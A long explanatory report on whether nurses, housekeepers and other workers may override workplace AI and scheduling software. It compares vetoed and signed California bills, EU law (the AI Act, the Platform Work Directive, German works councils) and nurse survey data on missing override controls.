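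Newsom's objection still has some force, because questions of motive can be hard to separate from medical ones. If the hospital's reviewers honestly thought the nurse had endangered a patient, and her expert witness thought she had saved him, the Commissioner might have to judge whose account was more believable. The bill also protected only decisions within a worker's scope of practice, and whether a decision falls within that scope can be a clinical question.

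The Commissioner could refer such questions to someone with clinical training. She could ask the state nursing board for an opinion, which would use existing expertise but might be slow, or appoint an independent nurse or physician to review the chart. A court or an arbitrator could hear experts from both sides, as they do in malpractice cases. Texas relies on peer review committees, but a nurse may not trust a committee connected to the employer that punished her.

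The federal bill would reduce the problem by protecting an override that the professional judged appropriate at the time. The Department of Labor would need to decide whether she really made that judgment, but not whether she was right. It would also have to consult the health department before issuing regulations. California's legislature could meet Newsom's objection by adding a clinical referral to AB 2575 and leaving the rest of the complaint process unchanged. His objection is a better reason to amend the bill than to leave workers without protection.

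The veto left hospitals with the powers they already had. National Nurses United overstated its effect when it said, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto "gives hospital corporations a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. California separately protects health care workers who complain about the quality of care, and courts allow some claims by employees fired in violation of public policy. A nurse who reports a bad alert therefore has clearer protection than one who only refuses to follow it.

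Newsom had already vetoed a similar bill in September 2022, AB 858, on workers' rights concerning health information technology and clinical guidelines (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2022). It would have gone in the same place in the Labor Code as AB 2575. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any new version will go to a different governor.

### AB 1979: a duty to preserve judgment

AB 1979 requires health facilities whose licensed clinicians use decision software to take reasonable steps to protect the clinicians' independent judgment. Nonalgorithmic explains that the law also forbids AI to perform on its own the functions that California reserves for license holders. Newsom's office announced the law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call" in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

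Under the law, a nurse can argue that the hospital has not taken reasonable steps if an alert starts an order automatically and she has no way to stop it. She could make the same argument about a protocol that requires nurses to obey the alert. But the hospital might argue that a training session, a line in its policy manual, or a telephone number for reaching a physician counts as a reasonable step.

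AB 1979 does not include AB 2575's specific protection against punishment for an override. Bihorac likewise writes that California strengthened the requirement that judgment stay with the clinician but did not enact the proposed protections for disagreeing with an algorithm. A nurse fired for an override could try to use AB 1979 as evidence of public policy, as Kirk used Missouri's nursing law. She would need a lawyer and probably several years, and a court might not agree.

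### SB 947: a human check before discipline

SB 947 applies across industries. From July 2027, an employer will need a human to corroborate certain automated outputs before disciplining or dismissing a worker based on them. This human review covers decisions about workers, so it does not permit them to depart from software instructions on the job.

SB 947 protects workers from software's mistakes much better than it protects them from a rule against overriding the software. Suppose a hotel's app reports that a housekeeper took 40 minutes to reach her next room because the elevator was broken, but the app doesn't record the reason. A manager who checks before disciplining her should discover it. If a delivery company disciplines a driver for following only 70 percent of the software's route, however, and he did leave the route, the manager can confirm the figure and still discipline him.

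Before the bill passed, lawmakers weakened it by removing an appeals process for workers, a right to sue to make an employer comply, and coverage of contractors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). The last change excludes many drivers who get their work through apps. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said "it should be a stronger bill" but welcomed the principle that an algorithm should not fire anyone without human oversight.

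Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025. Known as the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7 would also have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that the bill would have banned employers from using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion. Newsom said he shared the concerns of the bill's author but considered the rules too broad. In his veto letter, he criticized "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even routine digital tools, according to *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* by Fisher Phillips, an employers' law firm.

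AB 2575 reached Newsom a year later without any duty to notify workers. Its supporters had dropped that duty, the part of the bill most likely to draw his earlier objection, but he vetoed it over a new objection.

Unions had told Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). One of the new laws forbids employers to predict a worker's emotional state. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with software that scores her empathy. She called the signings "a big win for us," though she was unhappy about the vetoes.

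### Laws in force elsewhere

The Texas law that lets nurses refuse to do anything that would break nursing rules comes closer to a right to override than either new California law does. The table compares it with the newer bills and laws on the four things an override right needs to work.

| Bill or law | Permission to override | Override control | Protection from retaliation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
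| Right to Override Act (proposed) | Yes | Partly, through timely overrides and training | Yes | Fines, damages and reinstatement |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Implied | No | Yes, if the override was the only reason | Complaint to the Labor Commissioner |
| AB 1979 (signed) | A general duty to preserve judgment | Perhaps, as a reasonable step | No specific ban | None specific to overrides |
| SB 947 (signed) | No | No | Only a human check before discipline | No private right to sue |
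| Texas nursing law (in force) | Yes, for acts that would break nursing rules | No | Yes, subject to peer review | Lawsuit for damages |

Some laws require a human decision without protecting the person who makes it. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified professional, not an algorithm, to decide whether a health plan can deny care as medically unnecessary. But a reviewer who has to meet a target based on the algorithm's predictions may follow all of its recommendations, and the law doesn't expressly protect her if she doesn't.

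Outside health care, warehouse workers have the closest equivalent to a right to override. Under a California law in force since 2022, a worker at a large warehouse does not have to meet a quota that would prevent her from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety laws, and her employer cannot punish her for missing it. New York, Minnesota and Washington have passed similar laws.

Suppose a scanner tells a worker to pick 300 items an hour, and she can do that only by skipping her break. The law lets her take the break and fall behind. It gives her control over her pace only when the quota conflicts with one of these protections, and it does not let her choose the order in which she picks the items. California's Labor Commissioner enforces the law and may have to decide whether a quota prevents a worker from following safety rules, which can be a technical question too.

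## What does European law give workers and human overseers?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that make and use certain AI systems to make sure somebody can override them. The Platform Work Directive protects staff from punishment for overriding automated decisions, but only if they supervise those decisions at companies that organize work through apps, such as Uber. Neither law gives a nurse or a housekeeper a general right to depart from software's instructions. In Germany and some other countries, though, employees can elect a works council, which can block monitoring software until the employer agrees to terms. Those terms can include a right to override.

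### A system that someone can stop

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in employment. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's article on human oversight, requires the companies that develop these systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. She must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse the output," and to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

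This requires an override control much more clearly than the American bills do, but it lets the provider either build the control into the software or specify measures for the customer to carry out. A sepsis alert could come with a cancel button, or with instructions for the hospital to let a clinician cancel the order. The overseer's powers also need only be "appropriate and proportionate." OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), by the Swedish union lawyer Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam, notes that it is not yet clear how providers are to meet the requirement.

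Technical standards should eventually supply the detail, because the Act presumes that a system built to an official standard complies. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

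### Who gets the authority

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers "deployers," the organizations that use a system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need.

The most useful word in Article 26 is "authority". If a hospital names its charge nurse as the overseer of a sepsis alert, but its protocol requires her to start fluids whenever the alert appears, she has no real authority over it. The hospital has probably breached Article 26. An overseer who had to meet a target as tight as the one naviHealth gave its case managers would face the same problem.

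The Act requires that a competent person be able to override the system, but the employer chooses that person, who might not be the worker who sees the mistake. Article 26 expressly leaves the employer free to organize its own staff. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, would gain no power under the Act if his hospital had assigned oversight to a physician in another building. The hospital could comply and still require him to follow the protocol.

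The training rules make the same division. The Act originally required employers to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this requirement. Employers must now take measures that "support the development" of that knowledge, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement for overseers did not change. A nurse in Hart's position could therefore receive an hour's general course on AI and never learn that nobody had tested the alert on dialysis patients.

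### Which software, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include AI intended for hiring, decisions about promotion or dismissal, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. It also covers software that allocates tasks, but only if it does so based on a worker's individual behavior or personal traits.

That condition could exclude much of the software that workers want to override. A housekeeping app that ranks rooms by checkout time and VIP status does not use the housekeeper's traits, and neither does a routing program that orders a driver's stops by distance. If the hotel also uses the app to evaluate how fast the housekeeper cleans, that use is probably high-risk. The hotel would then need an overseer for her performance score but perhaps not for the room order, even if that order slowed her down. Software that only follows rules written by people may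 fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

Clinical software can instead qualify as high-risk because it is a regulated product. A sepsis alert, for example, qualifies if it counts as a medical device and an outside body must assess it before sale. Annex III also lists emergency triage systems.

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind employers. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, they apply from August 2, 2028. The EU explained that missing standards and unfinished national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

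*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for systems already on the market before the new dates. The Act generally applies to those systems only if their design later changes significantly. An employer that buys a performance-scoring program in 2027 could therefore keep using it without an Article 26 overseer. Public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

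The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it created another way to narrow Article 14. For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where other product laws already offer equal or better protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there, including Article 14. Overall protection must not fall. A provider might therefore be able to follow a medical device rule on oversight instead, but a hospital's nurses would have to check whether that rule also lets someone reverse an output.

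### Can a worker enforce the AI Act?

The EU AI Act does not ban employers from punishing a human overseer for overriding an AI system. In 2028, for example, a warehouse could appoint a shift manager to oversee software that scores its pickers, then give her a written warning for reversing a low score because the picker's scanner was broken.

Like anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, she could complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products meet EU rules. It could investigate whether the warehouse had really given her authority. Fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. She would not receive the money, and the Act does not let the surveillance body withdraw her warning.

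EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act. The shift manager therefore has clearer protection if she reports that she lacks the authority to override the AI than if she overrides it. American nurses are in much the same position.

The shift manager's best argument probably lies in national employment law. According to OnLabor, employers in most EU countries need a valid ground to dismiss someone. She could argue that a company legally required to give her authority cannot treat her use of it as misconduct. A labor court might well agree, but courts have not had to decide this because Article 26 does not yet apply. The argument would not help the picker if he ignored the software himself.

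The EU AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, even if those workers do not oversee it. The Act does not require the workers' consent, but it lets countries and collective agreements give workers more protection.

### The overseers whom the law protects

Unlike the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, protects human overseers from retaliation. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it.

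Suppose an employee at a ride-hailing company reviews drivers' accounts. The software flags a driver for fraud because his trips were longer than expected, and recommends closing his account. She finds that the trips were longer because a bridge was closed, and she keeps the account open. If her manager later gives her a poor appraisal for rejecting too many recommendations, she can argue that he is punishing her for doing her job as overseer.

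She has this right even if no union negotiated it. It also covers software with fixed rules, because the directive applies to automated systems whether or not they use AI. The directive does not require a particular button, but if her screen let her only confirm a closure, the platform could hardly claim to have given her authority to override it.

The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, so protecting that person also protects the worker. Without that protection, the review can become a formality. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled that the staff who reviewed Uber's deactivations had only a token role, according to OnLabor. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated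 systems.

Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If an evaluation finds that decisions have violated workers' rights, the platform must take steps, such as changing the system or switching it off, to prevent further violations. An overseer who has repeatedly reversed the same kind of error would have good evidence for such a change.

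### What the driver gets

Article 11 of the directive gives the driver a different right, the right to human review. He can ask for an explanation of a decision and speak to a contact person who has the authority to discuss it. If the platform closes his account, it must give him written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. He can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated his rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate him.

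Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, also helps the person being judged by restricting decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a decision can count as automated even if a human takes part, when that human has no real influence on the result. An employer that wants to avoid this restriction therefore has a reason to let its reviewers disagree with the software.

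Neither rule permits drivers to ignore the app while they work. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing about Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, say platform drivers accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. These drivers need a right to refuse such rides without losing work, because human review helps them only after the platform has acted against them.

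The directive's safety article may give him some help. It protects people in an employment relationship by forbidding platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their health. The directive makes that relationship easier to establish by presuming that a person is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

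Other laws can protect a worker who doesn't follow the app for a legally protected reason. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. The same reasoning would not obviously cover a rider who took a different street because he thought it was faster.

### Four countries on time

The directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own national laws, and they had until December 2, 2026 to do so. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans.

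Some large countries are far behind. France was still drafting its law, and its labor minister had said the law would be late. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had recently called on the federal government to produce one.

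The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't add protections it lacks. So if a reviewer of driver accounts in Berlin is fired for overriding the software, she must rely mainly on ordinary German dismissal law, while a reviewer doing the same job in Tallinn can use Estonia's new rules.

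The Commission can take countries that are late to implement a directive to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing the whistleblower directive. Such fines put pressure on governments but do not compensate the reviewer. Late laws may also be weaker than unions hoped. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn other countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws.

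### What a works council can block

Co-determination means that an employer must get the agreement of its employees' elected representatives before acting on certain matters. In Germany, a works council represents the employees of one workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance.

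German courts read "designed to monitor" broadly, to cover any device capable of monitoring. Suppose a hotel wants an app that tells housekeepers which room to clean next and records when they finish. The works council has a say even if the manager promises never to look at the times, because the app collects them.

The hotel has to negotiate before it installs the app. If the hotel goes ahead alone, the works council can ask a labor court to stop it. If the talks fail, either side can take the matter to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. The committee can impose an agreement, so the works council can delay the app and shape its use but may not be able to block it permanently. Since 2021, it has also been easier for the council to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense, because the law presumes that the council needs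 one.

The works council could ask for these terms:

> Housekeepers may clean their assigned rooms in any order, except for rooms that the front desk marks as urgent. The app shall show the whole list and accept rooms in any order. The hotel shall not use departures from the app's sequence for appraisal or discipline.

The third term fits section 87(1) no. 6 best, since it limits how the hotel monitors behavior. The hotel could object that the order of rooms concerns the work itself, which the provision does not cover. Section 87 also gives the council a say over certain health measures, so the council could answer that constant trips between floors endanger housekeepers' health. Even if that argument is weak, a hotel that wants the app running before Oktoberfest may accept the first two terms to avoid months of conciliation.

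If the hotel signs, the result is a works agreement, which applies directly to every employee it covers. A housekeeper can herself rely on it in a labor court, and she cannot give up her rights under it without the council's consent. An American union member usually depends on her union to take a case to arbitration.

German law also gives employees some protection when the employer skips the negotiation. If a measure that burdens employees needed the works council's agreement and the employer did not get it, courts generally treat the measure as ineffective against them. A housekeeper could therefore argue that she need not follow an instruction that depends on an unlawfully installed app. This is close to the opposite of "obey now, grieve later." She would still be safer asking the works council first, because she risks a warning if she has misjudged the council's rights.

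Co-determination depends on whether the employer can monitor staff. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labor Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts through a web browser, and the employer could not see what they did. The company could set rules for using the tool without the council's agreement. A tool that recorded nothing about staff but gave them bad advice might therefore fall outside section 87(1) no. 6. Most German workplaces, especially small ones, have no works council.

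Employers and works councils seldom publish their agreements, so it is hard to tell how many include a right to override. Sector-wide collective agreements are easier to find. Spain's 2021 agreement for banks gives employees a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables, except where the law allows such decisions. An employee who disagrees with one can ask people designated by the bank to intervene. Those people can reverse the software's decision, but the right mainly protects employees who are the subject of the decision. It does not cover a bank clerk who thinks a program has wrongly rejected a customer's loan.

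### Employees outside the platforms

The EU now protects overseers at a ride-hailing platform better than overseers at a hotel chain, even if the two companies use similar software. The Platform Work Directive does not cover the hotel chain, and the AI Act does not ban retaliation against the chain's overseers. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes this wider gap in conventional employment and adds that a system can satisfy privacy law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

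The Commission plans a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. On November 30, 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible for it, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. It does not appear to have done so by December 5, so there is no official text to show whether the act would protect workers who override AI recommendations.

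The two law professors want it to require risk assessments, independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. These measures would help workers who have been assessed by software, and might get a bad room-sequencing program switched off. But they would not by themselves let a housekeeper depart from the program's instructions during a normal shift.

The Commission could close the gap for overseers by extending the directive's ban on retaliation to all employers. Workers directed by software would need a further rule, such as one that lets them depart from an instruction when following it would be unsafe or plainly wasteful, with the same protection from punishment. That rule would be harder to draft, because a warehouse cannot let everyone choose their own tasks, but it could let employers keep control of urgent jobs, as hotels do with VIP rooms.

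### What unions and employers want

In 2020 the main EU-wide organizations of unions and employers signed a framework agreement on digitalization under which humans should remain in control of AI at work. They left national unions and employers to put this into practice and did not specify which human would be in control.

They disagree about whether the principle needs a new law. The European Trade Union Confederation has called for a directive on algorithmic systems at work. Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the EU's rules, according to the Finnish article *Pomoni on algoritmi* (Demokraatti, 2026). The postponement of the AI Act gives her some reason to worry.

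BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, has opposed new legislation on algorithmic management and argues that existing law already covers the risks. It has a point, because existing requirements overlap. A hotel that scores its housekeepers with AI may have to satisfy privacy law, safety law, the AI Act and a works council, and each may require its own assessment. But the argument is weaker for the right to override. Outside platform work, none of these EU laws expressly forbids an employer to punish an overseer who reverses a decision, and adding such a ban would create little paperwork.

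Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October survey of small and medium-sized companies in the EU, in which 42 percent already used AI or algorithmic management and nearly half distrusted AI for staffing decisions. A manager who shares that distrust might welcome a supervisor who catches the software's mistakes, but may still not want the law to require this oversight.

Aloisi and De Stefano also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of jobs. This suggests that employers can give workers a say without losing the benefits of the technology, but three firms are too few to prove it, and the experiment concerned consultation rather than overriding.

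After the Commission adopts a proposal, the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on it. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and five years later only four countries had fully put it into law. If the Quality Jobs Act takes the form of a directive and moves at the same speed, most hotel and hospital workers will wait until at least the end of 2031.

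## What can a worker do when the software has no override?

A worker may have permission to override software that gives her no way to do it. A nurse can disagree with a patient's acuity score, but if she cannot edit it, the hospital may still use it to decide how many nurses to send. She can write down her own assessment and tell a supervisor. Whether that helps the patient depends on what the supervisor is required to do.

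### How many nurses lack a control

The most widely cited figures come from National Nurses United, which surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January 18 and March 4, 2024. In hospitals that use devices to capture images and sound and assess patients' pain or wounds, 29 percent of nurses said they could not change the software's assessments. In hospitals that use scores to predict a patient's outcome, the risk of a complication, or whether the patient is on schedule to go home, 40 percent said they could not modify the scores to reflect their clinical judgment.

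Both percentages exclude nurses whose hospitals did not use the relevant tools, and the union's announcement does not include their number. If half of the respondents worked with outcome scores, the 40 percent would be a fifth of everyone surveyed.

Later accounts often omit this detail. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's magazine, reported that 29 percent of nurses could not override "the system" when they disagreed with it. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* applied the 40 percent figure to all respondents. An article in American Nurse said that most nurses can't override the algorithm, but neither figure supports that claim.

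The survey is almost three years old, and the union was calling for an immediate pause on AI in health care when it published the results. But there appears to be no newer count of nurses without an override control. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) in November. The report drew on focus groups with nurses and still cited the union's 2024 survey.

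In 2023 the union surveyed a different group of 1,042 nurses. About 250 of them said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest, according to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. Of those, 17 percent could override the algorithm, 31 percent could not, and 34 percent needed permission from a physician or supervisor.

### No control on the screen

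An override control may be missing from the screen, restricted to supervisors, or removed in a later version of the software. An employer can also make a working control useless by treating overrides as poor performance or by giving workers too little time or information to decide.

Without an override, nurses cannot correct acuity software when it leaves out some of their work. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco, teaches patients about their care throughout their stay. She told Hwang that the acuity system gives her points for this only when a patient is about to be discharged. An extra hour spent explaining care to a frightened patient on the second day does not count toward staffing. Craig Cedotal, who treats children with cancer at Kaiser in Oakland, said the system also does not count the hours nurses spend preparing and double-checking chemotherapy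 before a child arrives.

Half of the nurses in the 2024 survey said their employers used software to calculate acuity, and 69 percent of that group said the scores did not match their own assessments. National Nurses United says these errors can lead to more errors, because the software relies on what nurses have entered in the chart, and nurses on short-staffed shifts enter their notes late. The scores then come out too low, so the next shift is short-staffed as well.

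Kaiser told Healthcare Brew that its AI tools do not make medical decisions or replace human assessment. That may be true of treatment decisions, but a score that determines how many nurses are on the ward still affects how much treatment they have time to give.

### A control only a supervisor can use

Senator Edward Markey, who introduced the Right to Override Act, has described nurses who cannot override clinical software without permission from "a supervisor who is three floors away," according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

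Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal about a similar problem. The hospital's software flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because it hadn't accounted for his leukemia. But she said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a physician approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, which could expose him to infection and increase his costs. The test was negative, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

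UC Davis disputed this account of its rules. It told the Journal that drawing blood after an alert was recommended but not required, and that it did not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care." It said a nurse who felt strongly that the protocol made no sense for her patient should use her judgment and contact the physician.

In both versions the nurse calls a physician, but only one requires her to wait for approval. The hospital's policy may have been more flexible than Beebe realized. Even so, a nurse who believes she needs permission to skip the test will draw the blood, whatever the policy is. UC Davis could easily have fixed that part of the problem by printing "recommended, not required" on the alert. The negative result does not prove that the test was a mistake, because sepsis can kill quickly and hospitals test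 many patients who turn out not to have it.

Scheduling software can put the control out of a nurse's reach in the same way. HCA Healthcare, a large hospital chain, uses a program called Timpani in more than 130 hospitals. Nurses who took part in Wells and Park's study said a scheduling program had made them work six shifts in a row, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Wells and Park open with a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone on staff who can override the scheduling system.

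HCA Healthcare quotes a much happier user, Kalli Lynch, who coordinates nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. She says Timpani is easy to use and lets her change schedules electronically from anywhere. Both accounts can be true, because Lynch creates the schedule and the other nurses have to work it. She also likes that staff can enter their preferences in the app, but someone still has to grant them.

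### Changes that a later version undoes

Employers regularly update or replace software, which can remove a control that workers depend on. Nurses at Keck Medicine of USC, a hospital system in Los Angeles, used to have acuity software that gave clear examples of how to classify patients and let them add reasons for a higher score. Hwang reports that when Keck announced it would switch to Clairvia, an Oracle program, the nurses worried that the new scores would be much less transparent.

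A routine software update could remove a control that workers won in bargaining, though no public report appears to describe a case. Las Vegas hotels use a HotSOS setting to keep housekeepers near their stations, and a new version could reset it. At the West Coast hotel where housekeepers choose their own room order by pressing "come back later," the vendor could remove the button without knowing what they use it for. A union can protect its members by negotiating for the result, such as "housekeepers choose the order of their rooms," instead of for a particular button.

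### Overrides that lower a worker's score

A nurse may be free to depart from a script or a target and still be marked down for it in her evaluation. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses from Kaiser's call centers said managers routinely criticize nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, or summon them to performance meetings. They also said call time affects their monthly performance scores.

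Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line with a suicidal patient for more than an hour until the police arrived. She knew the call would throw off her average for weeks. Another nurse wanted to comfort a woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer, but stopped herself because she feared a reprimand for "going off script."

Kaiser denies that it uses average call time to assess staff, and says humans review the tools it uses in its call centers. Sanchez has not seen Kaiser fire anyone over long calls, but she has accompanied colleagues to meetings where the only criticism was the length of a call. The California Nurses Association was starting contract talks with Kaiser the month the article appeared, so each side had a reason to promote its own account. If Kaiser's denial is accurate, the company would lose little by promising in the contract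 not to use call length to evaluate or discipline staff, and its nurses could stop keeping track of how long their calls take.

### No time or information to judge

Some alerts give a nurse so little information that she cannot tell whether to override them. In 2023 UC Davis tried the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe told Scientific American that its alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed up and found nothing. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the Journal about the hospital's sepsis alerts.

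Scores can be just as opaque. In Coda Story, Kennedy and Cockerell's *I'm a neurology ICU nurse* describes a system that gave patients seemingly random scores on a scale of "one to infinity." Nurses had previously used scores to argue that a patient was too sick to share a nurse, but nobody could say which of the new scores were high. Letting nurses edit the scores would not have helped much, because they would not have known what number to enter.

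Lack of time has a similar effect. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires staff to check each one. He told Hwang that he could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts, because he has to call the attending physician and both have to write a report. Kaiser says it tests and monitors its systems rigorously. If Mitchell's estimate is right, though, the hospital could save more of his time by shortening the report than by adding an override button.

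Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and health care lab at Johns Hopkins University, argues that AI tools should show which signals triggered an alert. A nurse who knew that a single reading had triggered it could check that reading first.

### Five nurses or six?

Suppose a hospital ward has 20 patients, and its software assigns each of them 3 hours of nursing care during the next 12-hour shift. That makes 60 hours, or five nurses. The charge nurse and her colleagues agree about 16 of the patients, but they think the other four are much sicker and need 6 hours each. By their count, the ward needs 72 hours (16 × 3 + 4 × 6), or six nurses, but they cannot edit the software's figures.

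With only a right to override, the charge nurse can disagree without being punished. She can write "72 hours" in her report and divide up the patients as she thinks best. For example, she could give the four sickest patients to two of her nurses, whose shifts would then be full. The other three nurses would have 36 hours for 16 patients who need 48, and each would look after five or six people instead of four. She would have decided which patients get too little care, but the ward would still be 12 hours short.

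The ward will get a sixth nurse only if the contract or the law requires the hospital to staff it according to the charge nurse's figure. It must also give her a way to find that nurse, such as an on-call list. If nobody is available, she needs the power to reduce the work. For example, moving four of the less sick patients to another ward with room would make up the missing 12 hours.

Meeting the legal minimum for staffing might not be enough. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on an ordinary medical or surgical ward, so four nurses would meet the minimum for 20 patients. But hospitals there must add staff when patients need more care, and acuity scores help determine how many.

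The hospital has a financial reason to resist. If a nurse costs $60 an hour, a sixth nurse costs $720 for a 12-hour shift, and adding one to both shifts every day would cost about $526,000 a year. Managers may also suspect that a charge nurse who can always have a sixth nurse will always ask for one. The hospital could send the nurse first and review the requests every month, since requiring a review before the nurse arrives would leave that night's patients with five nurses. If the monthly reviews showed that wards regularly had nurses to spare, managers could raise it with the charge nurses.

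When management at Keck announced the switch to Clairvia, the nurses demanded to bargain and prepared to picket. Management then stated in a memo that only a licensed registered nurse could make the final decision about the nursing hours needed. Allysha Shin, a nurse in the neurological intensive care unit, told Hwang that nurses could now insist that a patient was sicker than his Clairvia score suggested and needed a nurse to himself.

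But about six months after the switch, the nurses noticed that the hospital was cutting the hours of resource nurses, who help the busiest units, because the software did not show enough demand for them. Shin's unit can easily admit six to eight patients in a shift, but management said it would staff only for the patients already there. The memo let nurses make the final decision on how much care a patient needs, but management apparently still decided which patients to count. A memo may also be easier for management to withdraw than a clause in a collective agreement.

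### What to do during the shift

A worker who can't override the software can still make a specific request and keep a record of it. A charge nurse who says "four patients need hourly checks, and I need a sixth nurse by 8 p.m." is harder to put off than one who says the score is wrong. She should note whom she asked, when, and what they answered. A housekeeper can ask her supervisor for permission to finish one floor first and write down how long she waited for elevators. If the supervisor refuses, she usually has to comply and file a grievance afterward ("obey now, grieve later").

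Workers should not enter false information to get a better result from the software. A nurse who exaggerates a patient's symptoms to raise his score may get an extra colleague, but she can also mislead the next person who treats him and put her license at risk.

### Comparing the remedies

An employer, a union or a lawmaker could fix a missing override in several ways, which differ considerably in who can enforce them and what they cost.

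| Remedy | Who can enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design duty on vendors | A regulator, if a law creates the duty | Redesign and testing, probably passed on in the price |
| Purchasing terms | The employer, or indirectly a union whose contract requires them | A higher price or fewer willing vendors |
| Configuration before launch | A union with a contractual say over new technology | Staff time and a later launch |
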